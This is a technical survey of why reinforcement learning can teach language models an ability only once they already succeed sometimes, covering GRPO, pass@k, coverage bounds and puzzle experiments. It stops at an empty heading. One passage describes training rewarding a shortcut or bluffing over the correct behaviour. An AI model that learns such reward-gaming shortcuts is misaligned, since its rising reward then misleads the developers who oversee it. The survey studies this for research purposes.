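# Training thresholds in AI: abilities that become trainable only once others exist

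## What it means for an ability to become trainable

In machine learning, a trainability threshold is the level of competence a model must already have before a given training method can teach it a given ability. These thresholds matter most for methods that train a model on its own output. A language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can copy a textbook solution that it would never have found. But a method that has the model attempt problems and reinforces the successful attempts can work only if some attempts succeed. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from this second kind of method.

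In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early case. They showed a model a few worked examples, had it write out reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions, and discarded the attempts with wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining attempts (continued its training on those texts) and had the improved model try the questions again. Where the model had failed, they also showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The method worked with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time when it was only given examples. After one round of training it managed 32%, and after 16 rounds its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%.

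The paper reports that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, "was not able to bootstrap" even in arithmetic, and infers that the starting model's performance "must be above chance" for the loop to work. This is weak evidence that size matters, since GPT-2 and GPT-J also differ in their training data. The arithmetic runs on GPT-J give a better clue, because they show one ability becoming trainable once another existed within a single experiment. Without the hints, the model generally stayed poor at sums of *n* digits until it had become good at sums of *n* − 1.

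### Rewards, groups and pass@k

The *base model* is the model before the training method under discussion is applied. Many authors use the term only for a model fresh from its first training on raw text, but the wider sense is more useful here because developers apply one training method after another. The model's *policy* is the rule by which it acts. For a language model, this is the probability it gives to each possible next token, given the text so far. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the policy produce attempts, gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and changes the model's parameters to make highly rewarded attempts more probable.

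The reward can come from a *verifier*, a procedure that checks the output, such as a unit test, a proof checker or comparison with an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and described it as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping methods such as STaR. Zelikman and colleagues, who developed STaR, had pointed out that discarding wrong attempts approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

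Most of the experiments in this field use some version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method samples a *group* of attempts at the same problem, 64 of them in the original work, and compares their rewards with each other. In the simplest version, an attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

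Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. A positive advantage makes an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean is 1/8, so the success gets an advantage of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8.

The original GRPO also divided this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the division in a variant they named Dr. GRPO, because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. For one success in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.33, by the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), so the division makes each advantage about three times as large. Division cannot help when all eight attempts fail or all eight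 succeed, because every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the parameters do not change.

How often a model succeeds therefore matters before training starts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it standard for programs. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and drawing 100 attempts per problem raised the share solved to 70.2%. For a single problem with success rate *p*, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. One problem printed in the paper has a success rate of 0.005, so 100 attempts include a correct program about 39% of the time. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether a base model was ready for RL. They reasoned that a policy that never samples a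 correct answer gives RL nothing to improve.

### Four things a threshold depends on

A *trainability threshold* is the level of prior competence a model needs before a given method, with a given budget, can teach it a given ability. The threshold depends on the model, the task, the method and the budget, so a claim about a threshold is hard to test unless it specifies all four.

Here, *model* means the network together with the way one prompts it, because the prompt alone can reduce a score to zero. Liu and colleagues tested the same network, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks with different templates around the question. With its parameters unchanged, it averaged 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with the template from a different model's training recipe.

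*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that trainability depends on the *task* and the *method*. A small base model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, it started at about 20% success, and all four RL methods tested taught it the task. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, it never found a path, and all four methods failed, although three of them had features meant to help when rewards are scarce. When the researchers mixed in an equal share of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the unmodified Dr. GRPO algorithm taught the same model the hard graphs. "Method" therefore has to include the training data, since judging by the first four failures would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

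People most often leave the *budget* unstated. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. When the training games showed the timely switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no RL run learned to switch on the original budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times as much.

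These runs also show that "fails" needs an agreed definition. Near the boundary, one run could learn the switch for nearly every rule while another with identical settings learned it for none. It therefore makes sense to define the threshold as the point at which half the runs succeed, much like the median lethal dose in toxicology.

### Emergence, grokking and policy thresholds

Emergence is the best known of three older ideas related to trainability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its main examples come from prompting models without further training. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored near zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better than chance. Trainability instead concerns what a model could be taught,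 which can include abilities it lacks when prompted. GPT-J, for example, couldn't do two-digit addition when prompted, but it learned much of it in one round of STaR training.

Wei and colleagues extended their term to techniques that have no effect, or do harm, until a model is large enough, and this is the closest precursor to a trainability threshold. Their example is instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. It hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon produced the same behaviour in smaller models with a different architecture, as one should expect if the threshold depends on the combination of model and method.

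Researchers still disagree about whether the sudden jumps in emergent abilities are real. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe the central dispute as one over whether the scoring produces them, because an exact-match score can stay at zero while the probability of the right answer rises. This objection is much weaker for RLVR, where the verifier's output is the training signal and is usually itself an exact-match score. A model whose reasoning has improved but whose answers all still fail gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense, and learns as little from it. The improvement still matters, because it brings the first success closer.

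Grokking is a late and sudden improvement within one training run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted those examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. On a graph this resembles the *take-off* of an RL run, the point at which success begins to rise quickly from near zero. But the grokking network had a correct answer to learn from at every step and had already memorized its examples, while an RL run in which every attempt fails has had nothing to learn from. In both cases, an experimenter who stops early cannot tell whether the improvement would have come later or not at all.

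AI companies' safety policies also use "threshold" to mean a level of dangerous capability that triggers an obligation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model that reached a "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a "Critical" level it required safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open new ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy also tied capability levels to required protections, before a substantial revision in February 2026. Companies choose these policy thresholds, unlike trainability thresholds, and a model can be below the policy threshold for an ability even when a modest training run would take it past that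 level.

### Two hard cases

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the common rule that RL might lift a model from solving 10% of problems to solving 80%, but a model that solves 0% will make no progress. This is right if the true success rate is zero, but a measured rate of zero doesn't establish that. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 200 samples, the number that Chen and colleagues drew per problem, would include no successes 99.8% of the time.

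Under the definition, whether an ability is trainable depends on the budget. A standard run in the key-and-hammer experiments made 102,400 attempts, which would contain about one such success on average and often none. The model is almost certainly below the threshold at that budget, but it may well be above it at a thousand times the budget. A claim that RL cannot teach an ability is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

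A success rate measured on one problem may be the wrong one to use, because skills carry over between problems. In one run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule for which the model had never tried the hammer during RL. Switching had succeeded often enough on other problems. Large sampling budgets have a different problem, which is that a verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. Waiting for one success in 100,000 is therefore useful only if it comes from the skill one wants to teach. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of these rested on faulty reasoning, and the model's written arithmetic became meaningless.

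Suppose that RL fails at every budget anyone can afford, while fine-tuning on 300 written demonstrations succeeds. The ability is then below the threshold for RL and above it for demonstrations. These results are consistent, and there is no further fact about whether the ability is "really" trainable. Developers routinely rely on this difference. For example, Prakash and Buvanesh mention fine-tuning on written solutions as a way around zero rewards, and exclude it only to isolate what RL can do alone. Fine-tuning on the 300 demonstrations also produces a new base model, which RL may be able to improve.

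Demonstrations do not always remove thresholds. A person or another model has to be able to write them, so they can't be used for abilities that nobody yet has. They can also fail. On one of the operations that Power and colleagues tested, their network was trained on up to 95% of the correct answers and still only memorized them within the training budget.

### Rarity, competition and judgement

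Thresholds arise in at least three ways, and the names used here are this reference's own. A *rarity threshold* arises because the base model rarely succeeds, and a larger budget moves it. Below a *competition threshold*, a rival behaviour earns more reward than the wanted one, so training drives the wanted one out. A *judgement threshold* is the point at which a model's judgements of its own work favour correct answers over wrong ones, so training on those judgements helps.

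A single run can face more than one of these obstacles. In the puzzles with the rarest switches, the hammer almost never had a chance to earn rewards, while the key, which usually works, kept earning them. Training cut the small probability that the base model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. Rarity and competition both contributed, but most runs recovered where Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues raised the budget, so rarity was the deciding obstacle at that level.

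## Why reinforcement learning stalls when success is rare

In GRPO and methods like it, a group of attempts changes the model only if it contains both a success and a failure. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a group holds $N$ attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$ and all of them succeed with probability $p^N$, so the share of groups that carry a signal is

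$$1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of attempts active if it contains both successes and failures. With groups of 16, almost every group is active when half of all attempts succeed, but only 15% of groups are active when the success rate is 1% or 99%. When success is very rare, two successes hardly ever fall in the same group, so the share of active groups is close to $Np$, where $N$ is the group size and $p$ is the success rate.

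A training run with 9,600 groups of 16 makes 153,600 attempts. At a success rate of 0.001, about 152 groups are expected to be useful. At 0.00001, the expected number is about 1.5, and the run has a 22% chance of containing no useful groups.

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. If instead one problem in a hundred has a 10% success rate and the rest are impossible, the average is still 0.001, but the run has about 78 useful groups instead of 152, all of them on the same few problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem on which every attempt fails as "inert training data".

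Training that has no effect still uses compute, since the model has to write all the failed attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, describes 156 training steps wasted on a task far beyond the base model. It advises checking first that some groups of attempts have mixed results, and stopping if the early steps produce none. This saves money but risks giving up on an ability that is rare yet trainable.

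Some training recipes replace groups that provide no signal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a recipe that samples 16 attempts per problem and discards any group whose rewards are all equal. Every group used in an update then provides signal, but the discarded attempts still use computing time. Finding one useful group takes about 63 groups at a success rate of 0.001, and about 6,250 at 0.00001. When successes are rare, the total number of attempts therefore largely determines the number of useful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a count of this kind predicts which runs take off, as the next section describes.

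### Why the wait grows as 1/p

Each success during training makes the next one more likely, so the success rate rises. The simplest model of this feedback is a policy that chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A softmax policy, the kind that language models use to choose tokens, turns scores into probabilities. With two actions it needs only one score, $\theta$, and it picks the rewarded action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward is therefore $p$.

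RL raises $\theta$ in proportion to how steeply the average reward climbs with $\theta$, and that slope is $p(1-p)$. To get the change in $p$, one multiplies the change in $\theta$ by the same slope again:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses equations of this type to explain why RL runs get stuck on plateaus. One factor of $p$ comes from sampling, since the policy learns from the rewarded action only when it takes that action. The other comes from the softmax, since raising the score of a very unlikely action barely changes its probability.

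While $p$ is small, the equation is close to $dp/dt = p^2$, and the wait before take-off is roughly $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting success rate. The exact time needed to reach a success rate of one half is

$$T=\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

This gives 13 units of time from a start of 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001. The learning rate sets the length of a unit. From 0.001, half of the time is spent reaching 0.002, and almost 90% of it reaching 0.01. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat and then rises suddenly, although the equation contains no jump.

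Schaul and colleagues point out that supervised training on demonstrations lacks the factor of $p$ that comes from sampling, because the correct action is in the data whether or not the policy would have chosen it. The equation becomes $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$, and training time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$. Starting from $p_0 = 0.001$ takes about 8 units of time, and starting from 0.00001 takes about 12.5, where RL would need 100,000. This is why a few hundred demonstrations can make an ability trainable when RL alone cannot get it started.

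The equation describes very small steps averaged over endless attempts. In a real run with rare successes, the policy stays the same for long stretches until a group happens to contain a success, so identical runs can start improving at very different times. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, shortens the wait to about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ if most groups contain several successes. But when a useful group contains just one success, the division only multiplies every useful update by about $\sqrt{N}$, and the wait is proportional to $1/p_0$ again. Replacing useless groups reduces the number of updates needed, but the first updates take so many attempts that the total number of attempts still grows as $1/p_0$.

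*Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of RL with unreliable verifiers, infers that RLVR cannot reliably take a model beyond what it can already produce. It bases this on the case of $p = 0$, where the wait for a success never ends. But a softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a language model's wait is finite, though it may be hopelessly long.

### How long tasks turn smooth progress into a steep threshold

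Many tasks need a series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the others, it completes 20 steps with probability $r^{20}$. The table applies this to the run of 9,600 groups of 16.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Expected useful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about one in a million | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 122 |
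| 0.8 | 1.2% | 1,626 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8,393 |

As the reliability of each step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the run goes from almost certainly having no useful groups to having over a hundred. A developer tracking only the success rate of the full task would see close to zero at both points. Steady improvement in the base model can therefore make an ability trainable quite abruptly. Once progress starts, it is fast, because raising the reliability of each step by a tenth multiplies the success rate by almost seven.

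Real models violate the independence assumption in ways that usually make the threshold less steep. They sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and their errors cluster on the harder problems. Suppose the average reliability is 0.5 because it is 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the other half. The model then completes about 6% of all attempts instead of one in a million. It has plenty of successes to learn from on the easier half, but whether that helps with the harder half depends on how well the skill carries over.

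Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Their network can already carry out each step but has to learn which instruction to apply next. When only the final answer earns a reward, the network learns short chains of steps. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so it provides almost no information about how to adjust the network. Supervised training on the intermediate results lets the network learn chains beyond this length.

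The proof starts from a nearly random policy, whereas pre-training usually provides a better one. It also keeps part of the network fixed and uses an idealised task in which a wrong sequence of steps almost never leads to the right answer. Mixing short and long problems can remove the barrier, as discussed in the section on reaching beyond the base model.

### Coverage and the cost of searching

The two-action model describes one algorithm, but another might search for rare successes instead of waiting for them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much more efficient this could make any algorithm that can only sample responses from models and query the rewards for those responses. The answer depends on *coverage*, how much probability the base model already assigns to good responses.

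They measure coverage against an ideal policy $\pi^*$, the one with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to any response $y$ to any prompt $x$:

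$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy produces a certain proof half the time and the base model produces it one time in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one.

Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of $C_{\text{cov}}$, $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ and $e^{\beta^2 d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the policy can change. An algorithm can avoid this bound only by querying the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for long texts. When the penalty is weak and $d$ is large, the two exponential terms are enormous, so the minimum number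 of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$.

The proof uses a case where only one of a vast number of responses is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. The algorithm must either guess settings of the policy until one makes the good response likely, which takes exponentially many guesses in the dimension $d$, or sample from the base model until that response appears.

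The bound counts samples drawn from the model, which measures computation. The number of rewards requested can be much smaller. Earlier researchers had designed an algorithm that needs few rewards even when coverage is poor, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses and, in its first phase, requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. The computation it needs still grows with the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards it requests does not. This helps when each reward takes an hour of an expert's time. It matters much less in RLVR with a fast automatic verifier, where computing time is usually the main constraint.

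Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real models. In the theorem, training changes only a final layer of weights on top of fixed features, whereas ordinary training can change the whole network. The hard example also has only one prompt, so the model has no easier problems to learn transferable skills from. The theorem shows that no algorithm can overcome poor coverage on every task of this type, but a particular task may have structure that makes the search far shorter.

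Coverage has to come from somewhere, and for language models the main source is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied why this works as well as it does. They define a *coverage profile*, which for a sampling budget of $k$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_k=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}\ge k\right]$$

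Here the responses $y$ come from the distribution behind the training data. The profile is the share of these responses to which the model gives a probability at least $k$ times lower than that distribution does, so lower is better. Chen, Huang and their co-authors proved that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$k$ sampling to work, where the method draws $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

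Their *coverage principle* is that next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, and does so faster than the loss suggests. A model's total prediction error over a response tends to grow with the response's length, because small errors on the tokens add up. Their bound on the coverage profile avoids this dependence on length, and the final profile in their experiments on a graph-reasoning task did not depend on length either. In the same task, however, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the prediction error kept falling, so a better next-token predictor is not always a better starting point for RL.

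The principle assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the data distribution, and that the data contain good responses to the task reasonably often. The second assumption matters most for rare abilities, because a model can cover the data well as a whole and still miss the skill a developer wants to train. Suppose one response in 10,000 shows some skill. A training set of 5,000 responses has a 61% chance of including no examples of it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give the skill a probability of zero. Its coverage profile would be 0.0001, which is almost perfect, yet RL could never begin to improve that skill.

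### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) worked out how the amount of training needed depends on response length. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of $L$ tokens, each with $V$ possibilities. A model that guesses at random is right with probability $V^{-L}$, which is one in $10^{20}$ for 20 tokens with ten possibilities each.

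Suppose the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient (the family of algorithms that includes GRPO) can then reduce the error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward requests roughly proportional to $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ falls only as a power of the response length $L$, such as $1/L^2$, the number of requests grows polynomially with $L$ and may be practical. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow as $V^L$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the *base model barrier*.

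The barrier also limits a model whose average success rate is high. If all prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, getting the overall error below 5% means training on the prompts near the bottom 5% of the ranking. The number of attempts this takes is roughly one divided by the probability of a correct response at that point. If the base model is only guessing on those prompts, its good performance on the rest does not reduce this number. Better pre-training algorithms do not generally remove the barrier, because in the worst case, raising the model's success rate on its weakest prompts above chance takes about as many labelled examples as supervised training would need to reach the target error by itself.

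Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The trained model gave the correct answers higher probabilities over most of the range, but at the bottom both models' estimated probabilities were zero. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because a probability estimated as zero may only be very small.

Rewards for intermediate steps let the model find a long response one piece at a time. A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits has $10^{20}$ settings, but if each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, 200 tries would be enough. Similarly, when a verifier can check the response after every token, the worst-case number of reward requests drops from about $V^L$ to about $LV$. The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of getting the next token right after a correct beginning. For the 20-step task with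 0.5 reliability per step, checking each step would take about 40 tries on average, compared with about a million when only the final result counts. Foster and colleagues have a similar result, in which token-by-token exploration depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses.

This analysis's assumptions make the contrast as sharp as possible. As in Foster and colleagues' theorem, the features are fixed and only the weights on top of them change. Some setting of those weights must also score every correct token above its alternatives by a clear margin. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which raises the chance of finding one. When only one response is correct, a verifier that can judge every beginning of it in effect already contains the response. For a mathematical proof or a research project, building a reliable judge of partial work may be as hard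 as finding the solution, so step rewards often shift the difficulty from finding the solution to building the judge.

### When a rival behaviour earns more

Besides succeeding too rarely, a model can succeed for the wrong reasons. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, constructed a small example in which such successes decide the outcome. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but accepts "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. It rejects everything else.

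Always writing 1 therefore always succeeds, while always writing 2 is a shortcut that works half of the time. Suppose that the base model writes 1 with probability $p_0$ at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability $p_0$. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is also 2 and the prompt is the right one, which has probability $(1-p_0)/2$. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if $p_0$ is greater than 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues proved that, with very large batches, training converges to 100% success if $p_0$ is above 1/3 and to 50% if it is below.

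A larger budget cannot rescue a model that starts below the threshold. With $p_0 = 0.3$, about 34% of its attempts succeed, so useful groups are plentiful. Training then raises the success rate to 50% while it drives out the correct digit. Someone watching the reward would see a run that was going well and had levelled off. (Bluffing can play the part of the shortcut in more realistic settings, as the section on harmful skills discusses.)

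The threshold depends on the training method. Dividing each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation gives extra weight to prompt 2, where success is rarer and only the correct solution works. With large groups, this lowers the threshold in the example from 1/3 to 1/4.

The general version of the argument uses the *task-advantage ratio*, which is the probability of final success if the model takes a certain step, divided by the probability if it takes some other step instead. Training reinforces steps with a ratio above 1 and suppresses those with a ratio below 1. If every correct step keeps a clear advantage throughout training, the model learns the whole chain, and the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. Correct steps keep this advantage when, for example, each wrong step cuts the chance of final success by a fixed proportion.

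In parity problems, correct steps have almost no advantage over wrong ones. The model must discover which bits belong to a hidden selection and report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half of the time. If the base model chooses at random, the guaranteed advantage of a correct choice is $1/2^{d-1}$ for $d$ bits, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. The formula for useful groups implies that nearly every group carries a signal, but that signal gives almost no information about which choices were correct. A count of useful groups can therefore predict learning only when success is good evidence of the skill.

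In Barzilai and colleagues' account of training, the model chooses one skill from a fixed set at each step. Training changes how often the model uses each skill but cannot improve a skill or create a new one. They also train only on accepted attempts, and in the two-digit example the model cannot choose skills based on the prompt. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems resemble the favourable case, since a mistake usually makes the final answer less likely to be right. This is plausible for mathematics with definite answers. They leave open how to measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

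In some problems, a competing action only delays learning the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with a single choice among three actions and no sampling noise. When the policy started with 5% on the best action, 1% on the second best and 94% on the worst, it was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When it started with 1% on the best and 5% on the second best, it first moved towards the second best and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The best action in such a problem always gets more reward than the average, so training keeps raising its score, even while the competing action's score rises faster. In the two-digit example, by contrast, the correct digit gets less reward until the model is likely enough to follow it with another correct digit.

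Longer training can therefore help better answers overtake some of their rivals. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two such stages in a simplified model of RLVR, where training first strengthens likely but inferior answers and may then strengthen rarer, better ones once the inferior ones have converged. But the delay can be impractically long. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a sequence of decisions in which the scores of the best actions at later states keep falling throughout early training.

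A different update rule can shorten the delay. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) adjust each update according to how good and how surprising the action was. For single choices, they proved that in an idealised limit of the method, the time to escape a rival action grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

Problems can also interfere with each other when one network has to learn them all. Schaul and colleagues analysed two problems that have different correct actions but share a parameter that favours the same action on both. If the policy starts out succeeding on 10% of attempts at one problem and 1% at the other, then in their equations success on the harder problem falls at first. It recovers only after the policy has nearly mastered the easier problem, and by then success may be so rare that progress stalls for a long time.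 The effect disappeared when each problem had its own network, and also when supervised learning was used.

Training can make a rare correct solution even rarer. Suppose that half of all attempts at a problem succeed, but only one in a hundred succeeds by an unusual method. By a formula that Plyusov and colleagues derived, 85% of groups of 16 attempts then carry a signal but contain no example of that method. The figure is 49% for groups of two, which often carry no signal, and 8% for groups of 256, which usually include the method. In their simulations, updates from medium-sized groups shifted probability from rare correct solutions to common ones, even as the overall success rate rose. If only the unusual method would also work on harder problems, training on easy problems can make the model less likely to solve the harder ones.

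## What the base model must already be able to do

In theory, RL needs a base model with some chance of success, but it is unclear what the model must already be able to do to have that chance. It may need to produce a whole solution occasionally, or it may only need the component skills, which RL could learn to combine. Habits of reasoning, such as checking a result and trying another approach, may also determine how much RL can improve the model. Several research groups have tried to separate these possibilities by controlling what a model learns before RL starts.

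### Counting successes with keys and hammers

The puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give the most exact answer about whole solutions, because the researchers wrote all the text given to their models. In each puzzle, obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The default tool (the key, for a chest) works 80% of the time unless the lock has changed. If it has, only the other tool works, and it never fails. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has just failed can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

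If 5% of locks have changed, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left and the probability of a changed lock is $\pi$, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so switching to the hammer is better once $\pi$ is above about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and switches to the hammer if both tries fail.

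For each training set, a scripted player produced 9 million games, switching tools after each failure with exactly these probabilities. The researchers trained small transformers on the games, most with 10.7 million parameters. The base models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. RL that rewarded only leaving the room changed these figures to 10% and 77%. It moved the models towards the better choice in both situations and did not simply strengthen the habit of using the key, although most of the rewards came from using it.

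The researchers then made the timely switch rare by mixing in games from a player who gives up on the key only after four failures. They tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its default tool, and counted a run as having taken off if it learned to switch on more than half of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, 21 of 30 runs took off. At about 1 in 115, 10 of 30 did, and at 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did. The researchers suggest that most runs learned all the rules or none because the rules share one pattern, so success on any rule strengthens the same mechanism. They have not checked this by looking inside the models.

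The best predictor of take-off was the expected number of *successful groups*, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. Let $q_i$ be the base model's chance of doing this in one attempt at the problem in group $i$, and let each group hold $N$ attempts. The count for the whole run is

$$D=\sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

and the fitted probability of take-off is

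$$P=1-\exp\left(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\right)$$

About 10 successful groups give a one-in-ten chance, 35 give an even chance, and 80 give a nine-in-ten chance. Some groups carry a signal but don't count as successful. If some keys work and others fail within a group, the rewards are unequal and the model changes, but it learns nothing about the hammer.

The formula also explains why large groups did badly. The standard budget of 102,400 attempts makes 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. Runs find the hammer about equally often with either group size, yet 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Since only one lock in 20 has changed, about 20 of the 400 large groups could contain a successful switch, which is below the 35 needed for even odds. When the researchers presented the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs took off.

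For the 20 runs with larger budgets at a rarity of 1 in 232, the formula predicts 15.1 take-offs, and 15 occurred. The researchers fitted the curve to 400 runs that included these 20, so the close match is limited evidence for the formula. Stronger evidence comes from tests in which they changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and the model's size. In every setting, the count predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or the number of distinct problems solved.

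The number 35 is specific to this recipe. A run needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, and about one and a half times as many with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model. When the researchers predicted one setting from the others, the prediction failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and all the puzzles test one kind of decision. The researchers also tried a real pre-trained model, OLMo-3-7B, but its best version won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so they could not run RL on it.

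### RL on unfinished models

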